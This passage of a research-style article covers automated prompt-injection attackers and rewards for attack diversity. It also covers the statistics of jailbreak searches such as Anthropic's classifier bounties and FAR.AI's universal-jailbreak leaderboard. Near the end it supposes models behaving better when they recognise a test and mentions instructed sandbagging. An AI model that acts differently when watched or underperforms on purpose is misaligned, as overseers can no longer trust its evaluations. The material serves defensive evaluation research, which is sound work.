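The results on Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, are too sparse to settle much. The sweep broke six of 97 scenarios with nine techniques, and rewriting broke six with five techniques. *Climbing the Hill* broke five with seven techniques. Damianakis and Psounis report that the sweep covered between 25% and 400% more classes than the other researchers' attackers, but the underlying counts are five classes compared with four, two and one. The sweep added only two scenarios to the four that the original injection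 had broken alone.

### Does the taxonomy decide the result?

AutoPI writes its injections from the same taxonomy that the researchers use to count techniques, so its wide coverage could partly reflect the choice of taxonomy. To reduce this risk, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label every success three times from the text alone, with the attacker and the intended technique hidden. A label generally counted if at least two of the three agreed. In 78% of the scenarios that the sweep broke, at least one success showed the intended technique.

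This prevents AutoPI from getting credit for techniques it only tried to use, but the measure still counts only differences listed in the taxonomy. An attacker that invented a technique missing from the list would get no credit for it.

The researchers therefore also compared the texts without the taxonomy. They removed the details of each goal, turned the texts into vectors and calculated an effective number of distinct injections, which is 1 if all the texts are identical. In samples of 98, the sweep and PIMiner both scored 9.7, rewriting scored 8.0 and *Climbing the Hill* scored 5.9. With a different program for making the vectors, PIMiner scored 13.9 and the other three scored between 10.6 and 11.8. On scenarios that the original injection had not broken, however, the sweep scored highest with both programs.

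The evidence that the sweep is more varied than rewriting is therefore weaker than the difference between 31 and 20 techniques suggests. Comparing vectors is also an imperfect check, because superficial changes to a text can change its vector. A better test would be to train a separate copy of a model on each attacker's successful attacks and see which copy resists new attacks better. Damianakis and Psounis leave this test to future work.

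### Counting vulnerabilities another way

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between success and variety, using a different definition of a kind of failure. The system, developed mainly at Google, automatically looks for prompt injection vulnerabilities in agents. It defines a vulnerability as a combination of what the attack causes the agent to do, how the planted text persuades the agent, and where the attacker hides that text. Its "explore" component proposes tests of untried combinations, and its "exploit" component follows up promising ones.

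| Components used | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Some of this contrast follows from the design. When the exploit component worked alone, it could use only the ideas from an initial inspection of the agent, so its tests were bound to be narrow. Each component normally proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds. If that limit stayed the same when a component worked alone, the full system could run twice as many tests, which may explain some of the increase from 81 to 96.

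The total also depends heavily on the definition. The 96 vulnerabilities involved 43 consequences but only six methods of persuasion.

He, Mitra and colleagues tested defences, and their results show why a developer might want both measures. On AgentDojo, PIGuard reduced the share of successful tests from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more distinct vulnerabilities, leaving 78 of the original 96, compared with 84 for PIGuard. Neither reduced the number of methods that worked at least once. These differences are modest, so repeated runs might change which defence does better on each measure.

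A count of kinds also doesn't show whether the successes are spread evenly among them. He, Mitra and colleagues measure this with normalised entropy. If K is the number of possible kinds and q(i) is the share of kind i, the score is

H = −[q(1) ln q(1) + … + q(K) ln q(K)] / ln K

The score is 1 if all the kinds are equally common and 0 if every success is of the same kind. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker, the score for consequences was 0.90. With the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite it was 0.59, although the smaller model had a higher success rate on one of the two benchmarks (42.3% compared with 37.8%). The two models' scores for methods of persuasion were almost the same. An attacker can therefore use varied methods while repeatedly causing the same kinds of consequences.

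### How training narrows an attacker

Mode collapse is an automated attacker's tendency to repeat the few techniques that already succeed. Ordinary training can cause this because it rewards success equally whether the technique is familiar or new.

Suppose an attacker starts by using two techniques equally often. Technique A works 30% of the time and technique B 10%. In each round, a simple training rule multiplies each technique's share of the attempts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

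| Training rounds | Attempts using A | Attempts using B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 29% |

The success rate rises by almost half while technique B nearly disappears. After ten rounds, the attacker would use B about once in 59,000 attempts. A developer who looked only at the success rate would see steady improvement and miss the loss of technique B.

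Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, but it can have the same effect. The attacker writes a group of injections for a task, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that scored above the group's average. Damianakis and Psounis report that over 99% of the *Climbing the Hill* attacker's successful injections contained some claim of authority.

Rewarding variety did not stop two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, from becoming repetitive. The PIPETTE study (He et al., November 2026) explains that both methods measured variety in the wording. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding injections that shared few word sequences with each other or had dissimilar vectors. The attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same strategy. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus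 shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough, which is when the incentive to repeat itself is strongest.

Wording is a poor measure of strategy, partly because injections include task details such as names and account numbers. An attacker can therefore appear to vary its strategy when only its tasks vary.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for strategies that its earlier successes don't explain. The method has four steps:

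1. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. A program turns the descriptions into vectors and finds 32 recurring strategies, so that it can approximate each description as a combination of a few of them.
3. Another language model grades how fully the known strategies explain each new injection. The result is a score E, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.
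4. The attacker gets an extra reward of (1 − E) if the injection succeeds and nothing if it fails.

Without the last condition, the attacker could earn the reward by writing meaningless text that no known strategy explains. PIPETTE also updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier ones, so the attacker can't keep earning the reward by repeating one new discovery or returning to an old one.

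He and colleagues used the same score to plot a kind of discovery curve. As each attacker's successes accumulated, they tested how well its known strategies explained injections from an unrelated attack. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were about 0.35 and 0.77, respectively.

PISmith's score stagnated or drifted downwards after the first two updates. The number of strategies in a growing collection of successes can't fall, so any real drop in the score must come from how it is measured. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the calculation, which has room for only 32 entries. They also have not checked the grading model against human judgements. The curves support the idea that the older attackers had stopped finding new strategies, but they are weak evidence of how many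 strategies each attacker found.

### Which attacks make better training data?

Developers often train models on the attacks that red-teamers discover, so a practical test of variety is whether more varied attacks make that training more effective. He and colleagues ran the attackers on 560 tasks and trained a separate copy of the target on each attacker's successes. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. If a higher success rate meant better training data, the copies trained on PISmith's attacks should have been more robust.

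The researchers then tested each trained model on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that were not used in its training. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack, so a lower number means a better defense. Under imitation, the model learns to copy what it did when there was no injection. Under reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for finishing the user's task without following the injection.

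| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks left the model weaker than RL-Hammer's did in three of the four cases, but the small number of tasks makes this less conclusive. With 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four differences come from only one or two tasks. The largest difference, 47.5% against 27.5%, comes from eight tasks, which is borderline by the usual statistical standards.

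The Llama results are also little help in judging the effect of a higher success rate, because the two attackers had been almost equally successful on that model, at 27.3% and 25.2%. Only the Qwen results compare a clearly more successful attacker with a less successful one, and those results conflict. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that more successes make better training data, but it doesn't show that they usually make worse data.

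PIPETTE's attacks gave more consistent results, producing the most robust model in all four cases, with 3 to 11 fewer tasks broken than the alternatives. PIPETTE also broke more of the original tasks than either of the other attackers (70.5% on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama), so its reward for variety did not make it less successful. Using a wider range of strategies may even have helped it break tasks that the usual strategies could not.

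PIPETTE also supplied the most training examples, and He and colleagues acknowledge that dataset size and how the attackers sampled their attacks may explain part of the benefit. Size alone is unlikely to explain it, since PISmith's larger dataset did not consistently beat RL-Hammer's. Separate support comes from work on jailbreaks, where, according to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) held the amount of training data fixed and found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the data covered more attack skills.

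The 40 tasks are not a random sample either. He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple static attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, because two of the three test attacks needed about 250 attempts per task. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often the trained models would fail on the whole benchmark. A small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections for the test attacks, so a stronger attacker might find failures that these attacks missed.

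Some of the lowest figures may partly reflect a less capable agent, since an agent that stops early more often will also follow fewer injected instructions. After imitation training on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama completed 29.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%.

Repetitive training data can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* in which the attacks added to the training data clustered around two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks that the model had not been trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also describe a case at Anthropic, where training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted.

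### What developers reward

OpenAI and Google both try to prevent mode collapse in their attackers. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. OpenAI requires that the attacker not collapse into one style. It also trained the attacker against a group of defenders, which probably helps because a technique that beats one defender may fail against another.

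Google rewards the red-teaming system for Gemini 4 when it finds fundamentally different ways to manipulate the target, rather than new wordings. PIPETTE takes a similar approach. Rewarding variety doesn't guarantee a thorough search of each technique, since a general attacker broke fewer Gemini 3.8 Flash scenarios than one limited to a single technique.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how well either company's approach works. OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by inspection, and Google has not published its list of strategies or any coverage figures. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that developers report coverage alongside success rates. It would also help if developers published the number of successes and the number of kinds that appeared only once, so readers could calculate the Good–Turing estimate.

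## What does a long search that finds little show?

When a long search finds few failures, the target may be robust, or the attackers may have tried the wrong things. Researchers can use the results to put a statistical upper bound on how often the same attacks would succeed if the search continued, but not on how often untried attacks would succeed.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If each had a chance p of success, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

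e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a tester makes n independent attempts and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million attempts without a failure.

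The rule assumes the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half, the limit doubles. The rule also assumes the attempts are a fair sample of what the tester wants to know about. A tester who sends ten attack texts 100 times each has made 1,000 attempts but sampled only ten texts. If none works, up to 26% of all such texts could still work.

### Forecasting failures before the first one

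An ordinary test records only whether each response was a failure, which discards information about near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the target model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 almost always looks safe in a test that draws one response, but it may indicate that further queries would include some with higher probabilities.

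Their forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maximums. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel pattern, applies once they have converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

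Under this pattern, a straight line relates the highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. If one query in n scores above ψ, then

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to larger n. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by a constant factor. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. That reduces −ln p by a third, and the forecast reduces it by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

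| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Sampling one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly reveal no failures, but the forecast is that a million queries would include one that produces a failure in about 1 in 15 responses. Unlike forecasts of ASR@N, which extrapolate to more attempts at known tasks, this method extrapolates to more distinct queries.

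To test whether small samples of queries can predict results in larger ones, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one specific harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

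The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

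Counting only one exact sentence as a failure is a narrow definition. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 responses to each query and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in the text. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

Unlike the rule of three, the method can give warning of a failure before it happens. Both require future queries to come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. They also extended their forecasts at most about a thousandfold, while popular models receive billions of queries.

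### Thousands of hours against one kind of defence

The best-documented long searches tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

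Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first search in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for rewards up to $15,000. None found a technique that worked on all ten questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so some of its success came from being overcautious.

Anthropic then reduced the unnecessary refusals and opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. The challenge drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a technique that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one it considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

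The rule of three would have been misleading on the fifth evening. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, they had put in about 2,600 hours without a complete success. Under the rule, the expected number of successes in the remaining 1,060 hours would be at most 1.2. Even at that upper limit, the chance of four or more would be only about 3%. The chance of success had probably risen, because participants were learning which techniques got them through the earlier questions. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort.

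The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could update them as attackers made progress.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report four further campaigns at Anthropic, each against a different version of the defence. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the protected model to answer more than five of eight questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. A universal jailbreak must do this for all eight.

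| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but it also received the fewest attempts, 198,000 over about 1,736 hours of testing. At the two-stage system's rate, that many attempts would produce at most one high-risk vulnerability 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence of improvement, since at the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce none about a third of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the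 real uncertainty is probably larger.

The two-stage system provides direct evidence that a long search can miss failures that exist. The bounty programme's 569,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreaks, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that the two institutes tailored to the company's defences. They also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. The month after the final version's results appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced another automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes it as a more powerful kind of attack on closed models.

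### "No universal jailbreak" and "no jailbreak"

Whether a search finds little depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack, as Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates. SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

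The two results are consistent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in ordinary coding work.

Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug bounty company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The figures for the two previous Opus models were 130 and 91. The drop looks like real progress against known techniques, although the suspension cut the testing short. A buyer who read only "no universal jailbreak" could easily have assumed that no jailbreaks worked at all.

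### Two models that broke and two that held

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used the same attacks on several companies' models, which makes a search that finds few failures easier to interpret. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

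| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is an estimated cost per success for searches that found none, not a spending limit or the amount it took to break the models. Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three, assuming that up to three successes could have been expected, and calculated what each would have cost. Their breakdown gives the same figure, $14,200, for every model and area without a success, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on biology. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search more than how well the model resists attack.

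The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the true share could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed attempts make such a large number less likely, since expert choices worked far more often than random ones on the two weaker models.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have undercounted jailbreaks. In a sample that people checked, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of real failures. If its misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The researchers also left out feedback-driven attacks because of the expense, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

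Still, the experiment is good evidence of a difference between the models. The same attacks found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the method could clearly find them. In the first round of screening, the researchers also ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which should have made them easier to break than the high setting used for the other two.

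FAR.AI's earlier test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), is an example of searching in the wrong place. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly. Additional direct requests would have lowered the statistical limit without revealing the problem. A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, used unchanged, then succeeded every time after about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

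### How many hours does an expert need?

The time an expert needs to find the first jailbreak is often more informative than a count of zero failures, because it can show improvement even when every model eventually breaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is probably the same comparison. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

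The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a search that finds little in one area is little reassurance about another. The team needed about six hours in 2026 to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

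These hours are not comparable with the totals from bounty programmes, which add up many people's hours. Participants averaged about 16 hours in the first Anthropic bounty and about 11 in the public challenge. In the later campaign against the previous generation of classifiers, the four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours. The one universal jailbreak against the single classifier took 100 hours. A total of 3,000 hours may therefore consist mostly of searches that stopped too early, and 30 people who each spent 100 hours might find more than 300 who each spent ten.

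Time pressure makes this problem worse. Some outside testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. If finding a failure takes 30 hours or more, a tester with a few days may have time to try only one or two serious ideas.

Expert hours also measure only the first attacker's effort. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes, as happened with DeepSeek. A company that hosts its own model can block the technique once it finds out, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model already downloaded.

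### When the model recognises the test

A search can also find little because the target behaves better during tests than in ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and a model that reaches this conclusion may act more cautiously. If it recognises a share r of the attempts as tests, the measured failure rate is

r × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it does not)

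Suppose an agent takes a harmful action 2% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it recognises a test. A simple test that it recognises 20% of the time would give a failure rate of 1.6%. A tester might then build an elaborate simulated company, with invented staff and suspiciously convenient secrets, that the agent recognises 90% of the time. Despite the extra work, the measured rate would drop to 0.2%, an eighth of what the simple test found. If the agent recognised the simulation every time, further attempts would find no failures.

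This probably matters less for jailbreaks than for tests of what an agent does on its own initiative. A model receives much the same input whether a tester or a criminal sends a jailbreak, and it should refuse both. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. They caution that these answers may not reflect the model's behaviour in open-ended situations. Forecasting the answers accurately would not solve that problem.

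Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may be more willing to do something harmful because it believes nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform in tests when told to, but as of late 2025 it had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. The finding shows that models can adjust their behavior in a test, but not that this explains why any particular search found few failures.

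Testers can compare failure rates between attempts where the model's reasoning mentions a test and those where it does not. A large difference would be a warning, but finding none proves less, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Building scenarios from real usage records and checking the results against failures after release would help when recognition goes unwritten.

### A robust target or a poor search?

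How much a search that finds nothing should reassure a developer depends on how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose the developer starts out 95% sure that a universal jailbreak exists. If the search had a 50% chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers that estimate only to 90%. If the search had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to 66%. The developer can't tell which case applies from the number of hours or attempts alone.

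Researchers can estimate a search's chance of finding a weakness by running the same search on a target with a known one. FAR.AI's results on Grok and Gemini can be used this way, but attacks that break a weak model may not suit a strong one. An earlier version of the same defence is a closer comparison, but it can still mislead. Anthropic's bounty participants found universal jailbreaks in two versions of its classifiers, then missed the ones that outside experts found in the third.

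Near misses are also informative. If many participants in a challenge get through seven of eight questions, the target is probably close to breaking, and rising elicitation probabilities are a similar warning. If nearly everyone is stuck on the first question, the target may be robust or the attackers may share a blind spot. A Good–Turing estimate can show whether one attack has stopped producing new kinds of failure, but the developer also needs attackers who use other methods, preferably people who know the defence and have enough time to develop an idea.

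By mid-July 2026, several separate searches, including Anthropic's bounty and FAR.AI's static attacks, had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Together they are stronger evidence of robustness than one search of the same total length, because different attackers are less likely to overlook the same weakness. But Anthropic added a new classifier before FAR.AI ran its tests, so the searches did not all test the same system.
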